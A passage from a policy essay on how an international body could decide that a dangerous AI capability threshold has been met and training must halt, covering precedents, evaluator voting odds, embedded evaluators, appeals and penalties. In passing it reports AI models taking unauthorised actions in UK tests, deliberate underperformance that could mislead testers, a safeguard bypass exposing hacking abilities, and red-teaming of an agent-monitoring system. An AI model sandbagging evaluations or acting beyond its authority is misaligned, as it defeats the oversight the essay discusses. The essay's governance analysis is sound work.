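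An agreement also has to specify what happens after the declaration. The WHO's 2020 declaration left governments to choose their own response, and many did very little. Syria's referral to the Security Council in 2011 had no practical effect. For an AI halt, governments could pass laws in advance that require companies to stop training when the declaring body gives notice, so that nobody has to negotiate the response during the crisis. However, the 2009 vaccine contracts show that when a declaration automatically moves large amounts of money, people will suspect the experts who advised it, even if they did nothing wrong. Publishing the experts' names and financial interests from the start would help.

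### Where the comparison fails

The bodies differ most clearly in speed. In all three IAEA cases, the Board took at least three years from the first evidence to a finding, which is about as long as AI companies have had capability thresholds. A similar delay would make a halt pointless. The WHO's record is more encouraging, since it took 30 days to declare COVID-19 an emergency, close to the 25 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its formal finding. But WHO officials could rely on well-understood tests for a known type of virus or, with COVID-19, on a genetic sequence scientists published within two weeks of the first report. No comparable test yet exists for most of the capabilities proposed as triggers.

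Evidence of danger is also harder for outsiders to find with AI than with outbreaks or nuclear work. Doctors, relatives and foreign hospitals may notice an outbreak even if a government says nothing. Nuclear work leaves physical traces. The IAEA was still asking Iran about uranium particles linked to a programme that, by the agency's account, had ended in the early 2000s. A model's ability to design a pathogen has no visible effects until someone uses it, and a developer can delete a test record or an early version of a model. Outsiders can observe large data centres and their power use, but these show that training may be taking place, not what the model can do.

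A further obstacle is that private companies own the evidence. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already enter privately owned plants, because governments that join those treaties must secure access for them, and AI companies could face the same legal duty. But nuclear inspectors mostly count and sample known materials, which they can do without learning to run the plant. Testing a model's capabilities takes weeks of skilled elicitation, often with the developer's own tools and staff. The model is also worth billions of dollars and could be dangerous if stolen, so a company may have legitimate security reasons to limit access. Outsiders will struggle to tell these reasons from a wish to hide something.

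Most of the coercive precedents involve powerful countries judging weaker ones. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty does not require them to accept the safeguards that Iran and Syria had to accept. With AI, the main countries under inspection would be the two with the most advanced companies. The WHO declared an emergency in 2020 over an outbreak centred on China, but the declaration did not force China to give up anything comparable to its leading AI models.

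## Who should decide that a trigger has been met?

Whoever declares a trigger met must see the evidence, act quickly, and be credible to the companies and governments that will lose money when training stops. The people who know a model best usually have a stake in the decision, while the bodies that outsiders would trust more rely on others for evidence. The table compares seven candidates. The speeds are rough estimates, since most of these bodies have never had to make such a decision.

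| Who decides | Access to evidence | Speed | Legitimacy | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Days to weeks | Low, because it judges its own case | It decides that its safeguards are good enough |
| A national government | Good at home if the law compels access, poor abroad | Hours to months | Strong at home, weak among rivals | It protects its own companies or punishes ones it dislikes |
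| A network of AI institutes | Good if members share models and results | Weeks | Strong on technical questions | Members share blind spots, or their governments forbid sharing |
| An international scientific panel | Whatever others hand over | Weeks | Strong on impartiality, weak on imposing costs | Governments reject its verdict |
| A council of states | Second-hand | Months | Strong, since members answer for the consequences | Bargaining and delay |
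| The United States and China jointly | Each sees its own companies' models | Days if they agree | Covers the leading developers but leaves out everyone else | Deadlock |
| An automatic rule | The agreed test result | Immediate | Strong if everyone accepted the rule beforehand | The test measures the wrong thing |

A developer sees the evidence first, so it can act quickly, as OpenAI did with Astra. But it also has a conflict of interest, which a legal duty to report would not remove. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't game, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI safety law alongside its own safety policy. An agreement should still oblige developers to report a suspected trigger immediately, because they will know first, but someone else should judge the report.

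Governments can act even faster. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose its hacking abilities. The government imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. Officials had no settled rule about what evidence justified this or who should decide. That speed would be valuable in an emergency, but China would be very unlikely to stop its own companies because of such a decision, and the US would not accept a Chinese one.

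A network of AI institutes would let members check each other's results if they could all test the same models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the US framework for reviewing models before release prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the other institutes would have to accept the American institute's results for most of the leading models without checking them.

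Governments might also refuse to obey a panel of scientists. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers whether a council of experts should decide when to relax an agreement limiting AI, and the difficulties apply equally to starting a halt. One government may worry most about unemployment and another about AI systems that escape control, and either may be more or less cautious than the experts. They would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. Finke suggests asking the experts narrower questions instead. Governments can more easily accept a panel's finding that a model completed half of an agreed set of projects than its opinion that AI has become too dangerous.

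Unlike a panel, a council of states has the authority to impose penalties, but its members' votes would depend on their alliances and trade as well as on the evidence, and a finding could take years, as it has at the IAEA. The United States and China could decide between themselves much more quickly, but either could prevent a halt by doing nothing.

An automatic rule avoids the vote, but people still have to choose the test, run it and score it. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. Finke says that, in general, the conditions that are easiest to check are often not the ones that best track the danger, and that companies with money at stake will try to influence the condition itself. An automatic rule is probably safer if governments can overturn it.

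### What officials can already do

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The process starts with a binding request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can run its own evaluation under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the first formal requests to 29 August. Two weeks later a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens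 AI providers with model recall"), the Commission had not publicly raised this power in connection with specific incidents before.

The Commission has done little beyond requesting information since October. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wanted it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. Almost three months after its first requests, the Commission was still collecting information. Its power is also limited to the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and go on training its successor in California. Using the power against American companies would be politically difficult too. When the EU announced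 an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

In the United States, Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the National Security Agency sets the threshold and that the order states it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

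Officials finalised the framework in August. They had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still secret when Conner wrote on 13 October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large AI companies have read it, but that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Officials have good reason to keep test questions secret but less reason to hide the rules, and no other government could accept a finding based on a threshold it had never seen.

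The main American step since then is the 3 December timetable for the White House accord, reported by CNA. It gives the companies' new auditors no power to stop training. Congress may go further, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form the Democrats' effort would take.

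Britain's AI Security Institute has technical skill but little formal power. It tests models that developers agree to provide. It can report what it finds but cannot order a company to stop. In late July its tests recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news. The guardrails Britain proposed in November do not include a power to halt training.

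### Amodei's blocking power and its critics

On 30 November Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block both the release of a model and its training or use inside the company, if either presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Anthropic's narrower June proposal called for an agency that could block or withdraw models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Adding training and internal use matters because danger can arise before release, for example from automated AI research.

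OpenAI's plan from the same month would have given up less control. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the plan's evaluator could not block deployment. It adds that policymakers would have to build much of what the plan depends on, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to assess models against them. Amodei's plan would need the same things, and the "well-defined administrative process" he wants would also need a rule about what evidence is enough.

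The AI Futures Project supports the blocking power, despite what Lifland calls "many huge problems", because it considers this better than trusting the companies. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and such a cap would not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular model.

A more hostile critic, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that nobody would oversee the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. He also argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would end up writing them and shutting others out. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, share part of this worry. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they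 favour setting thresholds for automated AI research but want to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Le Pogam is right that a blocking power needs a check, but he overlooks that officials can already force a model offline without a defined process, as the June takedown showed. A law that required published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would therefore restrain that power as well as extend it. An international agreement could add another check, because foreign institutes could repeat the regulator's tests. This would help against a regulator that declared a trigger met to hurt a company or ignored a trigger to protect one.

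### How many testers must agree?

Suppose five institutes independently test the same model, and any one of them can trigger a halt. Each detects a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe model 10% of the time. All five would miss a dangerous model only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so the group would detect the danger 99.8% of the time. But all five would clear a safe model only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the group would raise a false alarm 41% of the time.

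If a halt needs three votes, the chance of detection is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five institutes find the danger: 30.9% + 36.0% + 16.8% = 83.7%. The table repeats the calculation for every rule and shows how many unnecessary halts each would cause if the institutes tested twenty safe models a year.

| Votes needed | Danger detected | False alarm | Unnecessary halts |
|---|---|---|---|
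| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41.0% | About 8 a year |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 8.1% | 1 or 2 a year |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 0.9% | 1 in 6 years |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 110 years |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 0.001% | 1 in 5,000 years |

Requiring a unanimous vote is a poor way to detect danger, because the group would miss far more dangers than any one member would alone. A short hold on one model could reasonably require two votes, and a long halt for everyone could require three. The same arithmetic is a reason not to leave the decision to the United States and China. They would detect a danger 49% of the time if both had to find it and 91% of the time if either could trigger a halt alone, but the second rule would also cause false alarms for 19% of safe models.

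These figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent, but in practice they wouldn't be. The institutes may use the same tests, rely on the same records from the developer, or be misled by the same deliberate underperformance. If all five repeated one test and always got the same result, every voting rule would detect 70% of dangers with 10% false alarms, just as a single institute would.

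A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that for half of all models, shared evidence leads all five institutes to the same answer, and for the other half they judge independently. Each institute is still right as often as before. The group's results change as follows:

| Votes needed | Danger detected: independent | Danger detected: half shared | False alarm: independent | False alarm: half shared |
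|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 84.9% | 41.0% | 25.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 43.4% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When half of the institutes' answers come from shared evidence, the three-vote rule detects danger less reliably, and unnecessary halts rise from one in six years to about one a year. The one-vote rule loses half of its advantage over a single institute in detecting danger, and unanimity loses half of its advantage in avoiding false alarms. If the institutes began with a 10% estimate that the model was dangerous, three or more positive votes would raise it to only 61%, compared with 92% if they judged independently. It would therefore be a serious mistake to write an agreement that treats three votes as near-certain proof of danger.

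Institutes can reduce the problem by designing their own tasks and by recording their conclusions before they see one another's. They can't remove it, because they all get the model from the same developer. The calculation also assumes that every institute votes for what it believes.

### Let scientists find the facts and governments decide what follows

The EU already divides the work roughly this way. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission's AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office to a model it suspects of posing a serious risk, but officials decide how to respond.

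An international agreement could combine this division of work with a snapback-style default, so that a published test result starts the halt unless governments vote to stop it. Suppose a council of twelve governments needs eight votes for any decision, and seven members want a halt while five oppose it. If the halt needs a vote to begin, training continues because the supporters are one vote short. If it begins by default, the opponents are three votes short of stopping it, and even five supporters would be enough to keep it in place.

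This arrangement gives the testers more power than they may want, since their finding would usually settle the matter. The United States and China would also have to accept that other countries could outvote them. They might tolerate that if they had a right to leave the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. However, a government could give notice as soon as its own company's tests started to look bad, though four months of open warning would still be better for the other members than secret cheating.

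### Appeals

In the hypothetical case at the start, Meridian objected that its model had trained on near-copies of the test projects. Such a complaint deserves an answer, but if an appeal automatically suspended the halt, every company would have a reason to appeal. EU law avoids this problem by keeping a Commission decision in force while a company challenges it in court, unless the court suspends it.

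American aviation law also sets deadlines for appeals. When the FAA revokes an airline's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The airline has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and a separate safety board must rule on that question within five days of the request and on the whole case within about two months. An AI agreement could use the same structure. Scientists from institutes that took no part in the original tests would hear the appeal. The grounds should be narrow, such as that testers had the wrong model, that the model had been exposed to the answers, or that a grader made an error. Disagreement with the threshold should not be grounds for appeal, because companies should raise it before the agreement takes effect.

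When the institutes wrongly clear a dangerous model, the mistake is harder to appeal than a false alarm. A company will always complain about a false alarm over its own model, but there may be nobody with both the evidence and a reason to object to a wrongful clearance. One remedy is to let a dissenting institute, or any two governments, demand a second round of tests.

### Models that only the developer has seen

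A body can't declare that a trigger has been met if it doesn't know the model exists. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that public release is a bad time for the main safety check. Companies want to launch quickly, so they put pressure on testers. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. That would suit a capability trigger, but three months is a long gap if capabilities are rising fast. Developers should therefore also have to report any sudden jump.

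Evaluators who work inside the company could fill the gap, but thezvi reports that they are not getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. To test a model without taking its weights off site, a visiting team could bring sealed questions, run them on the company's machines and leave with only the scores. Testers would also have to confirm that the company had not substituted a weaker model. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the file they tested with fingerprints of the files that employees were using or training further.

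Military models are more difficult because a government might not admit that it has one. Inspectors could look for the large data centres needed to train it and ask what they are used for, but would have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The Commission has opened a whistleblower channel for breaches of the AI Act. An international body could open a similar one, but an employee of a secret military laboratory would take a far greater risk by using it.

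### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer, but they would suffer from an engineered pandemic as much as anyone, and a long halt would delay medicines and tools their people might need. They also have some bargaining power. The Netherlands makes machines essential to chip factories, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use, and any country with cheap electricity could host a data centre for a company trying to escape a halt.

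One way to include countries without an institute is to copy the IAEA's Board, which reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election. They could also nominate scientists to work in the other countries' testing teams, so that someone they trust would have seen the evidence. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the campaigners whose letter Uuk describes want the EU to back it.

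Giving an equal vote to countries with no AI company carries a risk, because they lose less from a false alarm and may support a halt on weaker evidence. The developers' home countries have the opposite bias. Requiring majorities in both groups to overturn a halt would stop the home countries from cancelling it by themselves. It would also let the other countries prolong a mistaken halt, so each halt would need an expiry date.

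## How could the decision be politicised or gamed, and what would prevent it?

Governments that accept the same evidence can still disagree in good faith about a halt, because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose a halt would prevent a disaster in which two countries would each lose 100 units. The leader in the industry would lose 10 by stopping, so it should agree only if the probability of disaster is above 10%, which makes the expected loss from the disaster greater than 10. The follower would lose 2 by stopping, so it should agree if the probability is above 2%. If both estimate the probability at 5%, the follower will vote for a halt and the leader will vote against it.

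Compensation can sometimes settle the disagreement. At 5%, a halt reduces each country's expected loss by 5. The follower comes out 3 ahead and the leader 5 behind, so the follower gains too little to compensate the leader. At 7%, the follower comes out 5 ahead and the leader only 3 behind. A payment of 4, perhaps in money or access to models, would leave both better off. Such a deal is possible at any probability above 6%, but a leader that expects payment has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose.

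The harder problem is that a dishonest government can vote as an honest one would. A leader that privately puts the probability at 15% can claim 5% and vote against the halt. A follower that privately puts it at 1% can also claim 5% and vote for a halt to stop its rival.

### Reactions to the September slowdown call

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a slower pace rather than a halt, but the essay still provoked this kind of suspicion. Within two days the Global Times, a state-backed Chinese tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) ("Chinese official outlet accuses the US"), the editorial alleged a hidden agenda of three measures: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, action against "distillation"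 (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and tighter security against the theft of model weights.

Amodei had openly asked for all three. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The Indian Express reports that Amodei also argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. Distrust of his company extends beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

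Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down while Chinese ones remain free to advance. He proposes starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. This answers the charge that he wants to shut China out of AI governance, but Beijing would still negotiate from a weaker position than it has now. Chinese officials who believe the talks are meant to weaken China's position would probably see an American finding that a trigger had been met as part of the same plan.

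Trump had the opposite fear, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Amodei argues for slowing down because an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Altman tried to flatter Trump by suggesting he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

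Trump and the Global Times could both be right, because they were worried about different policies. China would benefit if only American companies slowed down, and the United States would benefit if Washington restricted chips without slowing American companies. A halt that bound both countries at once would avoid both outcomes, but it would preserve the American lead, so China would give up more by agreeing to it if Chinese companies expected to catch up soon.

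Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Alberto, however, considers Amodei mostly honest, because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to bring it about.

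A person who warns about powerful AI can be sincere and still have a financial interest. Such warnings may attract investors and lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, but an actual halt would cut the growth those investors are paying for. Because a company has incentives in both directions, its warnings and reassurances are both weak evidence of whether a trigger has been met.

### How people could block a justified halt or force an unjustified one

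Most of the ways to prevent a justified halt are open to developers and their home governments, because they control the evidence. If a halt requires a test result, a company can avoid the halt by not running the test. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing by outsiders for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder. But a company can meet a testing requirement while making little effort to elicit what the model can do. It can also avoid a pre-release test by keeping the model internal, or rewrite a threshold as the model approaches it, as companies have already done with their own thresholds. It can also pressure the testers.

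An unjustified halt is more likely to come from rivals. A government's testers could exaggerate a finding, or its officials could leak one alarming transcript and withhold the many unremarkable ones. Exaggeration is hard to prove because experts disagree about what the evidence means. About a month after the White House accord, researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, cited recent AI break-ins in a call for independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, declined to sign because he attributes the break-ins mainly to engineering mistakes, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* ("Appeal on AI. Pioneers want a new body"). A government could cite only the signatories or only LeCun, depending on whether it wanted a halt.

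A country could also draft the trigger to disadvantage a rival. If one country's companies sell access to their models and another's let anyone download them, the first country could propose a trigger that applies only to downloadable models. Requiring every party to stop when the trigger is met makes this less useful, but a country could still choose a capability level that its rival will reach first.

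| Distortion | Main remedy | How the remedy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing, or hiding a result | Scheduled tests and penalties for withholding results | A halt costs the company more than the penalty |
| Weak elicitation | A second team using its own methods | The team gets too little time or access |
| Keeping a model internal | Embedded evaluators | The company limits what they see |
| Rewriting a threshold | Thresholds fixed in advance | New evidence shows that the threshold was wrong |
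| Pressure on evaluators | A legal right of access, and protected whistleblowers | The government itself applies the pressure |
| Exaggerated findings | Blind replication and disclosure of interests | Testers recognise the model |
| Selective leaks | Published reasons, with the full record open to every party | Secrecy rules keep back the context |
| A trigger aimed at a rival | A trial run on every party's models before signing | Later models differ from those in the trial |

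### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. In September, Amodei pledged to give such evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted in Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) ("The 'AI cold war'"). They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

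Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

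Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR ten days later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

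OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The Apollo Research agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's position at Anthropic, because thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
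| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Control over the report | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

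The other three OpenAI agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand and debug their models. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluation team. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

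ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and plans further embedded work. Thezvi welcomes them because OpenAI signed voluntarily, but he thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He is right on both points, judging by the published terms.

Outside evaluators can find and publish flaws in a company's safety work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the argument about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In October, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

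Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may soften their reports even if no one threatens them. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They say they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone because of OpenAI's comments, but removed nothing important to their conclusions except the confidential material OpenAI redacted. They also admit that, while drafting and editing the report, they considered the risk that it would deter other developers from inviting outsiders.

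A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fortune (2026) discussed in August, would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

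A halt agreement would also need to let embedded evaluators report suspected triggers directly to the declaring body. If the company could review or redact those reports first, the evaluators would know about the danger before anyone with the power to act on it.

### Testing a rival's model without knowing whose it is

A second team can expose weak elicitation only if it does more than check the first team's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and applying independent methods. Confirmation can show that a company reported a test honestly, but not that a harder test would have given the same result.

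Rival developers have already tested each other's models on a small scale. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, a finding made somewhat more credible by coming from a competitor. But both companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared, and neither faced a training halt if its models did badly.

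Governments would need a way to test unreleased models without exposing them to theft. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini in which Google never saw the test questions and the outside auditor, AVERI, never saw the model's weights. Both approved the testing code, and the hardware provided proof that the approved code was running. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

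American and Chinese teams could use a similar arrangement to test each other's models, with the results going to both the developer and the declaring body. It would suit a fixed set of questions better than weeks of open-ended elicitation with specialised tools. The teams would also need permission from both governments. TVN24 reports that the Trump administration blocked American companies from sharing models with Britain's AI Security Institute until about a month after the White House accord. If an ally can lose access like this, the agreement would need to give a rival a right to it.

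Hiding the models' origins would make exaggeration harder. A team might receive six unlabelled models, the new one and five older ones that everyone agrees lack the capability. If the team wanted to accuse its rival but could not tell which model was new, it would have a one in six chance of picking the right one. If it reported danger in all six, it would discredit itself. But experienced testers may recognise a model from its style or skill.

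### Whistleblowers, published reasons and disclosed interests

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test or hidden a result. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to punish staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024) also reports OpenAI's reply that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

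Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that OpenAI alleged a further breach of trust, which the researchers' statements had not mentioned.

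Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and that uncertainty alone may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. With a protected channel to the declaring body, staff could hand over evidence without having to judge which confidentiality rules applied, and companies could still discipline anyone who sold secrets or leaked them to the press. The protection would be much stronger if a company had to give written reasons for dismissing someone who had used the channel, and an independent tribunal could review those reasons.

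Publishing the reasons for a decision is the main defence against selective leaks, because other experts can then check whether a dramatic transcript is typical. Some secrecy is unavoidable, so evaluators should at least disclose how much the withheld material affects their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know when important information is missing, but it can't replace the evidence.

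Disclosing interests takes little effort and should be required of everyone involved in a finding. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* ("Anthropic chooses METR to evaluate the Claude models"). METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator with no money at stake may still fear losing that access. Goodfire's position is more complicated, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

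### How large must a penalty be?

A fine deters a company from hiding a result only if hiding it would cost more, on average, than reporting it. Suppose a halt would cost a company $5 billion, and the company has a 20% chance of being caught if it hides the result that would trigger the halt. If caught, it must both stop training and pay the fine. Hiding the result gives it an 80% chance of avoiding the $5 billion loss, for an expected saving of $4 billion. Because it has only a 20% chance of paying the fine, the fine must exceed $20 billion to make hiding the result unprofitable.

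Existing law falls far short of that. For providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act limits fines to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. With a fine that size, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery were at least 77%. If embedded evaluators and whistleblowers raised the chance from 20% to 50%, the necessary fine would fall from $20 billion to $5 billion.

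An agreement could also require a company that doesn't deliver a scheduled test result to halt training, just as if it had failed the test. This would remove most of the benefit of not reporting a result. A company whose test is late for innocent reasons should get a short extension if the evaluators confirm its explanation.

Fines do little to deter a government from concealing its own model. The other parties would have to threaten something it values, such as its chip supply, and be willing to carry out the threat.

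### Fixed rules or discretion?

Fixed rules leave less room for favouritism, but they give companies a reason to game results near the threshold. In the hypothetical case at the start, a halt required success on 20 of 40 projects. Succeeding on 19 projects instead of 20 could save a company billions of dollars, so it would argue over every disputed score. A fixed rule also misses any danger its drafters did not foresee.

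A panel with discretion can respond to the unexpected and question a score of 19 that falls suspiciously just below the threshold. But governments appoint the members, companies may later employ them, and either can pressure them. Even an honest panel would have trouble convincing the Global Times that it was not acting for Washington, or Trump that it was not helping China.

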